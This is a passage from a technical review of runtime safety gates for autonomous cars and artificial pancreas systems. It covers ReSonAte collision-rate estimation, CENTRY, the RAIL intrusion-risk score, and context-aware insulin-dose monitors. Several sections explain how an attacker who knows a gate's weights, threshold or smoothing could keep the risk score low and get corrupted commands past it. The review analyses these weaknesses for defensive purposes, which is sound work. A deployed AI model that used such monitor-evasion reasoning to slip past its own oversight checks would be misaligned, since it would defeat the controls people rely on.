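A self-driving car's monitors may report a blurred camera and an unusually bright scene at the same moment. These alarms alone don't show how likely a crash is, because that also depends on the traffic, on how much the driving network needs the affected camera, and on whether another system can still stop the car. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) described an early method that covers every step from the alarms to an expected number of collisions per minute. They developed it at Vanderbilt University and tested it only in simulation.

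### The bow-tie diagram

ReSonAte starts from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how an everyday event can turn into an accident. Threats are on the left and consequences are on the right. The lines between them meet in the middle at the "top event", when the system loses control of the danger. Barriers along the lines represent safeguards that can stop the chain of events.

The driving example has two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. Both are routine and harmless in themselves. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car using three cameras and should slow it in time. If the network fails, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. The second barrier is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar. It compares the distance to the obstruction with the car's stopping distance and overrides the network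 if the car is too close. A collision follows only if the braking fails as well. Emergency braking is therefore itself a gate, and ReSonAte estimates how much protection the network and the braking provide together.

Safety engineers have mostly used bow-tie diagrams at the design stage, with experts' probability estimates. Hartsell and colleagues update the probabilities while the car is driving, based on its current faults, the weather and the monitors' outputs. Simple image tests detect blur and blacked-out areas in each camera's images, and an out-of-distribution monitor detects unusually bright scenes. An alarm changes the estimated risk by changing a barrier's chance of success. A blurred camera weakens the network but doesn't affect the radar-based braking, while a failed radar weakens only the braking.

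Each event in the diagram also has a severity class with a maximum acceptable rate. If the event's estimated rate exceeds that maximum, the car can stop or take another precaution.

### From threats to collisions

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles that get in the car's way per minute. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the network copes with each, and *p*₃ the probability that emergency braking works, all for the current state. Then

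dangerous approaches per minute = *r*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *p*₂),

collisions per minute = dangerous approaches per minute × (1 − *p*₃).

Suppose that each of the two threats occurs once a minute and that the network handles each one correctly 90% of the time. The car then makes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 dangerous approaches a minute. If emergency braking succeeds 83.3% of the time, there are 0.2 × 0.167 ≈ 0.033 collisions a minute, or about one every half hour. If the radar fails, emergency braking never works and every dangerous approach ends in a collision. The collision rate rises sixfold to 0.2 a minute, or one every five minutes, even though the network drives as well as before.

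The radar's status may be uncertain. If the probability that it has failed is 10%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05 collisions a minute.

A collision rate can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. Hartsell and colleagues convert a rate *λ* into the probability of at least one collision during a time *t* with the formula 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). For one minute, this gives about 3% with a working radar and 18% with a failed one. If this probability is calibrated, a gate could use it in a cost rule for overriding the AI's recommendation.

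### Measuring the barriers in simulation

The success probabilities come from the CARLA driving simulator. To measure one barrier, Hartsell and colleagues generated scenes that contained only the threat it should stop, while weather and faults varied. They used 300 such scenes to measure how well the network handled a slow or stationary vehicle ahead. They assumed it would handle pedestrians equally well because they had observed similar performance.

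If the barrier failed in *k* of *n* scenes with a given fault, the estimated probability of success is

1 − (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of scenes keeps the estimate from reaching 0% or 100% after only a few scenes. The percentage alone doesn't show how many scenes were tested, because four successes in four scenes and nine in ten both give 83.3%.

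The barriers in the simulated car were weaker than those in the worked example. The network's success probability was about 42% with a clear centre camera and 35% with a blurred one. Emergency braking succeeded 83.3% of the time in little or no rain, about 70% in moderate rain and about 5% in heavy rain, which adds noise to the simulated radar.

Testing every combination of faults would take far more scenes. Each of the three cameras can be blurred or clear, and blacked out or not, which makes 64 combinations before the out-of-distribution monitor comes in. ReSonAte measures the effect of each condition separately and combines the results. If *P*(*b*) is the barrier's overall probability of success and *P*(*b* | *s*ᵢ) its probability under condition *s*ᵢ, then for *n* conditions

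*P*(*b* | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *P*(*b* | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*b* | *s*ₙ) / *P*(*b*)ⁿ⁻¹.

For example, if the network succeeds 40% of the time overall, 35% with a blurred centre camera and 27% with a blurred right camera, the formula gives 0.35 × 0.27 / 0.40 ≈ 24% when both are blurred. The formula assumes that the conditions are independent, both in general and among cases where the network succeeds.

### Estimated and observed collisions

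Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs. They varied the cloud, rain and standing water, and they brightened the camera images, blurred them or blacked out 15% to 30% of the pixels. The runs included these faults and difficult conditions but no attacker.

For six scenes of increasing difficulty, they averaged the results over 20 runs each. The paper's bar chart gives these rates:

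| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates separate the easy scenes from the hard ones, and the remaining differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. At a rate of 0.5 collisions per run, 20 one-minute runs would produce 10 collisions on average, and a count three higher or lower would be normal.

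Across all 608 runs, Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average they had observed. This gave the fixed rate an advantage, because nobody could have known that average beforehand. Even so, the observed collisions were about 26 trillion times as probable under ReSonAte's changing estimates as under the fixed rate, a log-likelihood difference of 30.9. That is an improvement of about 5% per run, so the evidence that the estimates contain real information is strong, but they add only modest information about any single run.

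The estimates are less reliable as exact numbers. Hartsell and colleagues grouped the runs by estimated collision rate and fitted straight lines to each group's average. On the line for all the data, an estimate of 3 collisions a minute corresponds to an observed rate of 1.8. On the line for estimates up to 1, an estimate of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.33. ReSonAte therefore tends to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. The underestimates matter more for a gate, because it approves recommendations when the estimate is low.

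The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. The network alone needed 24 milliseconds per cycle on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. With the monitors it needed 217 milliseconds, mainly because the out-of-distribution monitor is itself a large neural network. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.7 metres in the extra time. Hartsell and colleagues also smoothed the estimated rate over 20 readings. At one reading per cycle, these would span more than four seconds, so the smoothed rate would be slow to fully reflect a sudden danger.

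Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%. It fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers called these results preliminary and had not yet checked the estimates against collisions in many runs.

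Neither test shows how many collisions a gate would prevent by acting on the estimate. Hartsell and colleagues leave switching controllers based on estimated risk for future work.

### When barriers fail together

The equations in *ReSonAte* multiply the barriers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently in any given state, as Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge. The barriers can still share a weakness if its cause is part of the state. For example, heavy rain can impair both cameras and radar, and the calculation then uses lower success probabilities for both. But if the monitors do not detect a shared cause, the calculation can underestimate the risk.

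An attack on several sensors could be such a cause. If an attacker in the worked example fed false signals to the cameras and the radar at once, both barriers would always fail and every threat would lead to a collision, giving two collisions a minute. ReSonAte would estimate this rate correctly if the monitors detected both sensor failures. If they raised no alarm, it would still report 0.033 collisions a minute, one sixtieth of the true rate. The blur and blackout detectors would probably miss a false image that is sharp and fully lit. Other risk scores respond directly to signs of intrusion, but they also depend on a person or system detecting the attack.

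A shared cause of failure matters more when the barriers are more reliable. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 encounters fail together once in a million. If an attack also defeats both in one encounter out of 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. Reducing either barrier's independent failures would hardly lower that rate.

The formula for combining faults has a similar weakness. Suppose a network handles 90% of threats when at least one of two cameras is clear, and none when both are blurred. If blur is rare, tests of each camera will show 90% success whether it is blurred or not, because the other camera is nearly always clear. For two blurred cameras, the formula then gives 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 90%, although the true figure is zero. An attacker can blur both cameras at once, which random faults seldom do.

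Uncertainty about the state causes a further error. ReSonAte's general equations average the rate of dangerous approaches over the possible states, average the braking failures separately, and multiply the two averages. Suppose heavy rain is as likely as dry weather. In dry weather the network fails 10% of the time and the braking 17%, while in heavy rain they fail 50% and 95% of the time. With two threats a minute, the separate averages give 0.34 collisions a minute. Calculating the collision rate for each kind of weather before averaging gives 0.49. The driving tests avoided this problem because the system knew the weather.

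Even without an attack, the barriers may become less independent when engineers improve the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that training could in theory make a safety monitor less effective, and they found examples of this in a simple simulated vehicle. Suppose that a network makes 100 dangerous errors and that emergency braking corrects 90 of them. Training then removes 80 errors, all of which the braking would have corrected. The braking corrects only 10 of the remaining 20, so its success rate has dropped from 90% to 50% even though the brakes haven't changed. A risk estimate that still used the old rate would predict two collisions instead of ten. Engineers therefore need to measure the later barriers again whenever they retrain the network.

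### Finding rare dangerous scenes

ReSonAte's prototype car crashed almost once a minute, so its failures were easy to count. A car fit for the road would fail so rarely that random testing might never produce a failure. If a barrier succeeds in all 300 test scenes, the formula above estimates that it fails once in 302 encounters. At one threat a minute, that is an estimated failure every five hours, however reliable the barrier really is. Adding an equally successful second barrier lowers the estimate to one collision in about 63 days of driving, but only if we assume the two barriers fail independently.

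Some of the same researchers therefore deliberately looked for dangerous scenes. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues scored each scene by adding ReSonAte's estimated collision rate to a penalty for driving errors, such as running a red light or leaving the planned route. They called a scene high-risk if it scored higher than 95% of an earlier set of scenes.

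Two search methods were tested in CARLA. Random Neighborhood Search picks scenes at random until it finds a high-risk one, then tries similar scenes, for instance with slightly more rain. Guided Bayesian Optimization uses the results so far to choose the next scene, balancing unexplored conditions against those already known to be dangerous. Of the scenes chosen, 83% were high-risk with Random Neighborhood Search and 92% with Guided Bayesian Optimization, compared with 66% for plain random sampling. Guided Bayesian Optimization also took longer to search.

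The 66% for random sampling is surprisingly high, since only 5% of the earlier scenes were above the threshold. The earlier scenes were probably much milder, and a risk estimate based on them may not hold in harsh ones. The search also relies partly on ReSonAte's own estimate, so it may miss a scene that ReSonAte wrongly rates as safe unless the car makes a visible driving error there.

A collection of mostly dangerous scenes is useful for training monitors, but it distorts average failure rates. If most of its blurred-camera scenes also have heavy rain, some failures caused by the rain will be attributed to the blur. Engineers would have to correct for how often each condition occurs in normal driving before using such scenes to estimate the barriers' failure rates.

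### Updating beliefs about hidden causes

ReSonAte fixes its probabilities before the car sets out, whereas the model proposed in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) updates its own during operation. This model is for AI systems in general and was not designed for cars. It uses only an AI system's inputs and actions to estimate how much risk comes from the system's training data, its computing hardware and the AI model itself. These risks are hidden variables, so CENTRY represents each one by a probability distribution, which it updates after every observation.

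Suppose, in a simplified version of the driving example, that the gate initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an attack that has defeated both the cameras and the radar. It then receives an observation that is 100 times as likely during such an attack as in normal driving. Updating on this observation raises the probability of an attack to about 1% and the expected collision rate from 0.033 to 0.053 a minute. A second, independent observation of the same kind raises the probability to 50% and the rate to about one a minute. The gate could then act even though no single monitor had identified the attack. But if the attacker produces only observations that are as likely in normal driving as during an attack, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000.

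In each cycle, CENTRY predicts what the AI system will receive and do next, then measures surprise as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to what happened. It also infers which hidden risks best explain the observations and updates its own model. CENTRY chooses interventions based on the estimated risks rather than on surprise, because a surprising event, such as an unusual image, may be harmless. Each risk has a maximum acceptable level, called a budget. CENTRY may restrict a dataset, reduce computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval for risky decisions. Most of these measures change the AI's setup rather than replace a particular recommendation.

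The main safety guarantee in *CENTRY* holds even if the sources of risk are dependent, because it adds the probabilities of exceeding the budgets instead of multiplying them. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, however closely the events are related. To keep the probability of exceeding any budget over the next ten steps below 5%, *CENTRY* can divide the 5% equally among 30 cases, one for each of the three sources at each step, which limits each case to about 0.17%.

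The guarantee depends on how well the estimated probabilities are calibrated. If they could be too low by more than 0.17 percentage points, the guarantee would not apply in this example. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data, and there is very little for attacks. None of the three sources covers a manipulated sensor, although Banerjee and Raju note that engineers could add more sources.

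*CENTRY* also gives an upper bound on the expected delay in detecting a lasting rise in risk. The proof assumes that the model is given the size of the underlying change as soon as the change begins, which is unrealistic for a new kind of attack. Banerjee and Raju illustrate the whole system with invented numbers and describe how others could test it, but report no measured detection delays or false-alarm rates.

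## Limiting an attacked vehicle's AI with an intrusion risk score

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL, a gate that acts on a risk score. ReSonAte's developers had left acting on its estimate of how often a car would crash to later work. In RAIL, a neural network recommends a steering and acceleration command ten times a second, and the gate combines three signs of danger into a score between 0 and 1. Up to a score of 0.3, the network's command goes to the car unchanged. Above 0.3, RAIL mixes it with the command of a protective rule, such as a speed cap, giving the rule more weight as the score rises. A human driver can overrule both at any time. The researchers tested RAIL only in two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA.

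### The three signals

The curvature signal compares the curve the car should be following with the one it is actually following. Curvature is one divided by the radius of a turn, so a tight turn has a high curvature. RAIL takes the planned curvature *κ*_plan from the route and finds the executed curvature *κ*_exec by dividing the car's turning rate by its speed. A gap between the two may mean that the steering is faulty or that someone is tampering with it. The signal is

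*r*₁ = σ(|*κ*_plan − *κ*_exec| / *κ*_max),

where *κ*_max reflects the tightest curve the car can drive and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The collision signal depends on how soon the car would hit the most threatening object in its path. If the object is at distance *d* and the car approaches it at speed *v*, the time to collision is *d*/*v*, and

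*r*₂ = *e*^(−*d*/(*τv*)).

The constant *τ* sets the time scale. If *τ* is 2 seconds, an object 2 seconds away gives a signal of 0.37, and an object half a second away gives 0.78.

The LiDAR signal measures how unusual the sensor's readings are. Each scan contains 72 distances, and RAIL computes the scan's Mahalanobis distance *m* from a set of clean scans. The signal is *r*₃ = σ((*m* − *μ*ₘ)/*δ*ₘ), where *μ*ₘ and *δ*ₘ set the centre and scale. Wasif and colleagues intend it to detect an attacker who adds false objects, hides real ones or blinds the sensor.

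### What it takes to pass the threshold

RAIL gives each signal *r*ᵢ a weight *w*ᵢ and computes the score as

1 − ∏(1 − *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ).

If each *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ were the probability that signal *i* indicates real danger, and the signals were independent, the product would be the probability that none of them does. The score would then be the probability that at least one does. With the published weights of 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for LiDAR, it is

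1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃).

The table gives the score when some signals are at their maximum of 1 and the others are at 0.

| Signals at maximum | Score | Above the threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.300 | No |
| LiDAR | 0.300 | No |
| Time to collision | 0.400 | Yes |
| Curvature and LiDAR | 0.510 | Yes |
| Time to collision and LiDAR | 0.580 | Yes |
| All three | 0.706 | Yes |

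Wasif and colleagues argue that a single strong anomaly is enough to raise the score, and their example of a sudden drop in time to collision works. But an extreme LiDAR reading on its own would leave the score just below the threshold of 0.3, because the logistic function never quite reaches 1, and RAIL acts only when the score is above the threshold.

This matters most if an attacker hides a real obstacle. The road then seems clear, so the collision signal stays low, and the strange LiDAR reading may be the only warning. RAIL would approve the recommendation to drive on.

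The collision signal can pass the threshold alone only when it exceeds 0.75, which happens when the time to collision falls below 0.29*τ*. RAIL's car averaged 22.8 kilometres an hour in MetaDrive and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. At that speed, it must begin full braking while the time to collision is still at least 0.79 seconds to stop for a stationary object. The collision signal alone would therefore pass the threshold in time only if *τ* were at least 2.75 seconds. Wasif and colleagues do not give the value of *τ*.

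Adding up the signals with the same weights would never give a lower score than RAIL's formula. With all three signals at maximum, the sum would be 1, compared with RAIL's 0.706. This contradicts their claim that the formula avoids the underestimates of a score that adds up the signals.

### The score of a car that is driving normally

The curvature formula also doesn't match its description. Wasif and colleagues describe the signal as near zero for small errors, but when the car follows its planned path exactly, the mismatch is zero and the printed formula gives σ(0) = 0.5. The curvature signal would then always add at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the score.

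That would change how the gate behaves. An extreme LiDAR reading would now raise the score to 1 − 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.405, enough to trigger a response. A nearby object would trigger a response when the time to collision fell to 0.82*τ* instead of 0.29*τ*, almost three times as early. Tampering with the steering, however, would barely raise the score. A mismatch as large as *κ*_max raises the curvature signal only from 0.5 to 0.73, which adds 0.07 to the score when the other signals are normal.

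The published results suggest that the software does not use the formula as printed. In one test, Wasif and colleagues changed how RAIL learns but kept all three signals, and the average score was 0.12, below the printed formula's minimum of 0.15. The software probably shifts the curvature signal so that it starts near zero, as the description implies. If so, the table above applies, and neither the LiDAR signal nor the curvature signal can trigger the gate alone.

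### Sharing control with a protective rule

Let *a* be the network's command, *ã* the protective rule's command and *α* the rule's share of control, between 0 and 1. The car carries out

*u* = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αã*.

Acceleration commands run from −1 for the hardest braking to 1 for full acceleration. Suppose the network recommends 0.6 and the rule recommends −0.8. If the rule has a quarter of the weight, the car accelerates gently, at 0.25. If it has half, the car brakes very lightly, at −0.1. RAIL smooths the score over time before using it to set *α*, and limits how fast the command can change from one cycle to the next.

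Wasif and colleagues say *α* is learned and rises with risk, but they publish no formula for it. If *α* equalled the score, the network would keep 29% of the control even with all three signals at maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) describes another design that learns the weight between a trained controller and a safety controller. That design chooses the weight for each state to maximise expected reward, so a weight learned in normal conditions may not suit an attack.

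RAIL has several protective rules, among them a steering guard, extra braking and a speed cap. It scores each rule *k* by multiplying the three signals by that rule's own learned weights and adding the results, which gives a number *z*ₖ. It then picks a rule at random with probability

*e*^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ).

If the steering guard scores 2, extra braking 1 and the speed cap 0, RAIL chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The randomness lets RAIL try different rules, and it decreases during training.

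After each choice, RAIL checks whether the human driver takes over. If the driver does not, the rule counts as a success, less a small penalty for how much it changed the command. RAIL then adjusts that rule's weights. Without the penalty, RAIL learned to intervene too much, and the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 kilometres an hour and the share of successful trips from 85% to 74%. The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that a rule was right, because the driver may not have noticed the danger, or there may have been none.

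The driver's takeovers also train the network. RAIL penalises safety violations and takeovers, and it replays risky moments and human corrections more often during training. Since the gate is active throughout, the network learns to drive with the gate's help, and the tests don't show how well it would drive alone.

### Two simulated attacks

In the command-injection test, the attacker shifted either the steering or the acceleration command by up to half of its full scale. Each shift lasted 5 seconds and recurred every 30 seconds, with a random starting time and direction. Wasif and colleagues meant this to imitate an attack on the Controller Area Network (CAN), which carries messages between a car's electronic parts. They injected the false values after the neural network but before the gate, so RAIL could inspect and correct the corrupted command. The test does not cover an intruder who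 changes the command after the gate has approved it, which could happen on a real vehicle network.

In the LiDAR-spoofing test, the attacker replaced part of the scan with false readings of a solid object 4 metres ahead, again for 5 seconds in every 30. The car could swerve off the road or brake in front of other traffic to avoid it. The false readings also enter the calculation of time to collision, so one attack can raise two of RAIL's signals. This makes the attack easier to detect than one that hides an obstacle. But RAIL can't use the collision signal to tell a false obstacle from a real one, because both appear in the same LiDAR data.

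Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with three other driving systems. PPO is a standard method of learning by trial and error. HACO and HAIM also learn from a human who takes over during training. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained HAIM with one experienced driver at a simulated steering wheel, then tested it without supervision. A trip succeeds if it reaches the goal without a collision or leaving the road. A takeover is a human intervention, and an attack succeeds if the attacked trip ends in a collision or off the road.

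| System | Injection: successful trips | Injection: takeovers | Injection: attack success | LiDAR: successful trips | LiDAR: takeovers | LiDAR: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| HAIM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

RAIL did best on every measure. Its rate of successful trips was only slightly higher than HAIM's, but attacks against it succeeded about half as often. Even so, a human took over in 37% of RAIL's trips under command injection, so the gate did not contain the attack on its own.

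The figures also conflict with their definitions. A trip cannot both reach its goal safely and end in a crash, so the rates of successful trips and successful attacks should add up to at most 1. Under command injection they add up to 1.27 for HAIM, 1.33 for HACO and 1.02 for RAIL. Wasif and colleagues may have calculated the two rates over different sets of trips, but they do not explain the discrepancy. RAIL may well be more robust than HAIM, but the table does not reliably show by how much.

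RAIL and HAIM performed almost equally in normal driving. In MetaDrive, both completed 85% of trips, with 0.75 safety violations per trip for RAIL and 0.76 for HAIM. In CARLA, RAIL completed more trips (41% compared with 38%) but had more violations (12.4 compared with 11.3). Wasif and colleagues state that all systems in the MetaDrive comparison used the same inputs, but RAIL's car had 72 distance readings, and their HAIM figures are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for a car with 240. Wasif and colleagues seem to have copied the earlier results, so small differences in the MetaDrive comparison mean little.

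Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of RAIL one at a time. The share of successful trips fell from 85% to 67% without the collision signal, to 78% without the curvature signal, and to 83% without the LiDAR signal. It fell to 81% when all signals had equal weights, which meant that any signal at its maximum could pass the threshold alone. The drops to 83% and 81% could be due to chance, since RAIL's success rate had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between training runs.

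The complete system's results in this comparison match those for normal driving, so these tests apparently involved no attacks. That may explain why the LiDAR signal, which is meant to detect manipulated readings, seemed almost useless. The tests cannot show which signal protected the car when someone attacked it.

### False alarms and attackers who know the threshold

Wasif and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. The average score in normal driving was 0.15, but an average doesn't show how often the score passed 0.3. If the score passed 0.3 in 1% of cycles, RAIL would interfere about six times a minute, or less often if those cycles were consecutive.

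The paper calls RAIL's responses calibrated but does not test whether the score is a calibrated probability. The score never exceeds 0.706, so it cannot be one for a car in certain danger. A score of 0.3 therefore cannot be used in a cost rule as a 30% chance of an attack or a crash.

The simulated attacks follow a fixed schedule and do not adapt to keep the risk score low. An attacker who knew the score's weights could aim for a curvature signal of 0.5 and a collision signal of 0.4 while leaving the LiDAR readings normal. The score would then be 1 − 0.85 × 0.84 = 0.286, and the gate would pass the corrupted command unchanged. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested detectors of malicious messages on data from a real vehicle and found that they missed significantly more attacks when the attacker used knowledge of a detector to disguise the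 attacks.

An attacker could also exploit the smoothing. Suppose the smoothed score moves a fifth of the way towards the current score in each cycle. If the current score jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the smoothed score passes 0.3 after four cycles. In those 0.4 seconds, the car travels 2.5 metres at its average speed. If the manipulation were shorter than that, the protective rule would never gain any control.

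### Blending compared with switching

*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats a full switch of control, as in Simplex, as a special case of blending in which the weight jumps from 0 to 1. Intermediate weights avoid jolting the passengers and let the gate limit the AI only slightly when evidence of an attack is weak, but averaging two good commands may produce a bad one.

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and the network steers left while the protective rule steers right. Either turn would avoid the obstacle, but an equal blend of the two goes straight ahead and hits it. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, made the general point that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe.

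Blending can also destabilise a machine. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) proves that a weighted average of two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable alone. In a simple example, two errors, *x* and *y*, should both return to zero. At each step, one controller changes (*x*, *y*) to (4*y*, 0), and the other changes it to (0, 4*x*). Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. An equal blend changes (*x*, *y*) to (2*y*, 2*x*), so errors of (1, 1) double at each step.

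*Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) compares ways of handing control from a human driver to an automatic copilot in a driving simulator. Hard switching succeeded in 89% of cases, while a gradual method that uses a generative model to produce the commands during the handover succeeded in 93%. Hard switching also caused 6.5 times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as the gradual method. Simple blending, which uses the same kind of weighted average as RAIL, had the worst safety results and could steer the car off the track even when both commands were safe.

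RAIL is partly protected against this because its rules modify the network's command instead of planning a separate route. Blending in a speed cap only slows the car somewhat. The steering guard is more of a concern, since half a steering correction may not keep the car on the road.

A third approach is to find the safe command closest to the one the AI recommends. In the earlier example, the network recommended an acceleration of 0.6 and the rule −0.8. Suppose that any command of −0.2 or below is safe. An equal blend gives −0.1, which is unsafe. A switch gives −0.8, which brakes harder than necessary. This method gives −0.2. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe such interventions as smoother than switching, while switching is simpler and needs little computation. Finding the closest safe command, however,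 requires a mathematical description of which commands are safe.

Engineers can prove some blended controllers safe. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes one, but it may oscillate at the edge of the safe region if its two controllers have conflicting goals. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) consider blending hard to certify, partly because conflicting commands can cancel each other out. They also warn that a blend designed to be safe everywhere may involve the fallback earlier than necessary, so they chose switching. They tested it on a real wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

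The gate built by Jäger and colleagues predicted the robot's motion to decide when to switch. When it predicted only one 0.05-second cycle ahead, the robot strayed more than 5 metres in every setting. The robot stayed within the limit in all settings only when the gate predicted 15 cycles ahead. When a neural network drove the robot on an outdoor track and the gate predicted 12 cycles ahead, the robot deviated by at most 0.41 metres in three runs, and the gate intervened briefly about once per run. Jäger and colleagues tested faults and an imperfect network, but no attacks. RAIL has no comparable test on a physical vehicle and no proof that its blended commands are safe.

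The human override is also a hard switch. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a driver who looks up from reading, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If the car hands over control completely, the driver may cause a crash. A car that ignores unsafe human commands can prevent that crash, but it may also stay stuck when the automatic system finds no safe route and the driver tries to move it. RAIL always lets the driver override it, which protects against a gate that an attacker has misled but leaves the car exposed to the driver's mistakes.

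## Correcting insulin doses when an artificial pancreas is attacked

RAIL had to correct a steering command within fractions of a second. A gate on an insulin pump may have hours to act, but it cannot remove insulin the pump has already delivered.

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and an artificial pancreas doses it for them. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. A controller, often a phone app, predicts the glucose level and sends a dose command to a small pump. The controller also tracks insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that is still acting.

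The usual target for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages tissue such as the retina and can kill in extreme cases. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that controllers usually prioritize avoiding low glucose. The pump can only add insulin, so after an overdose the controller has to stop the pump and wait for the body to clear the excess.

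### Rules that depend on the patient's condition

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) presented an early gate for this loop, a monitor described in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They tested it with two controllers, the open-source program OpenAPS and a simpler one called Basal-Bolus. Neither controller has learned parts, but the monitor reads only the glucose measurements and dose commands, so it could supervise a learned controller in the same way.

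The monitor does not try to recognise an attack. It checks whether a command is dangerous in the patient's current context, which consists of the glucose level, the insulin on board, and whether each is rising or falling. Raising the dose may be right after a meal and dangerous an hour later. Twelve rules state when it is unsafe to increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin. One of them reads:

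glucose below target, glucose falling, insulin on board rising and above *β* ⇒ do not increase insulin.

An illustrative patient has a target of 120 mg/dL and a threshold *β* of 1.2 units. Glucose is 110 and falling, and the insulin on board has risen to 2 units. An attacker has altered the controller's software so that it commands the pump to double the dose. All the conditions hold, so the monitor rejects the command, predicts an overdose and sets the dose to zero. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL, the 2 units on board could bring it down to 50 without more insulin. With only 1 unit on board, glucose would fall to about 80, and this rule would let the command through.

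Analysts write the rules, and the monitor learns the thresholds from data. Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into simulated patients' controllers and collected the runs that became hazardous. For each rule, they looked for the tightest threshold that still covered those runs. If *r* is the margin by which a hazardous run exceeds the threshold, the method minimises the average of

*e*^(−*r*) + *r* − 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*r*)).

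A margin of 1 gives 0.49, while a margin of −1, meaning the rule would have missed the hazard, gives 1.60. The threshold therefore tends to settle slightly below the insulin levels found in hazardous runs.

Thresholds do not transfer well between people. For three of the simulated patients, thresholds learned from other patients missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with 0% to 2% for thresholds learned from their own data. Thresholds learned only from fault-free runs were also inadequate, giving no alert in 9% of hazardous runs. Researchers cannot overdose a new user to collect data on hazards, so those data would have to come from a simulation fitted to that person.

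The published rules also allow an increase in insulin whenever glucose is above target, however much insulin is on board. An attacker could add insulin during that time, and the monitor would raise an alert only after glucose had fallen below target, when the excess was already in the body.

### What the replacement dose prevented and what it caused

Zhou and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation. They connected OpenAPS to Glucosym, a simulator that models ten real adults, and Basal-Bolus to ten virtual patients in the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical testing. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, as during a night's sleep. For a limited time, they froze a value inside the controller, shifted it, or set it to zero or an extreme.

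Without a monitor, 34% of runs became hazardous with OpenAPS and 39% with Basal-Bolus, based on 8,820 runs in each simulator. With OpenAPS, the hazard occurred about three hours after the fault on average, and the share of hazardous runs ranged from 7% to 92% across patients.

The context-aware monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. When each step was scored separately, its false-alarm rate was at most 1% and it missed at most 2% of hazards. But each run has 150 steps, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the runs that stayed harmless. Those runs also contained faults, so this figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on an ordinary night.

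After an alarm, the gate replaced the controller's command until the patient was safe again. If it predicted too much insulin, it gave none. If it predicted too little, it gave a fixed maximum dose, whatever the patient's condition. Zhou and colleagues chose this crude correction so that they could compare four monitors on equal terms:

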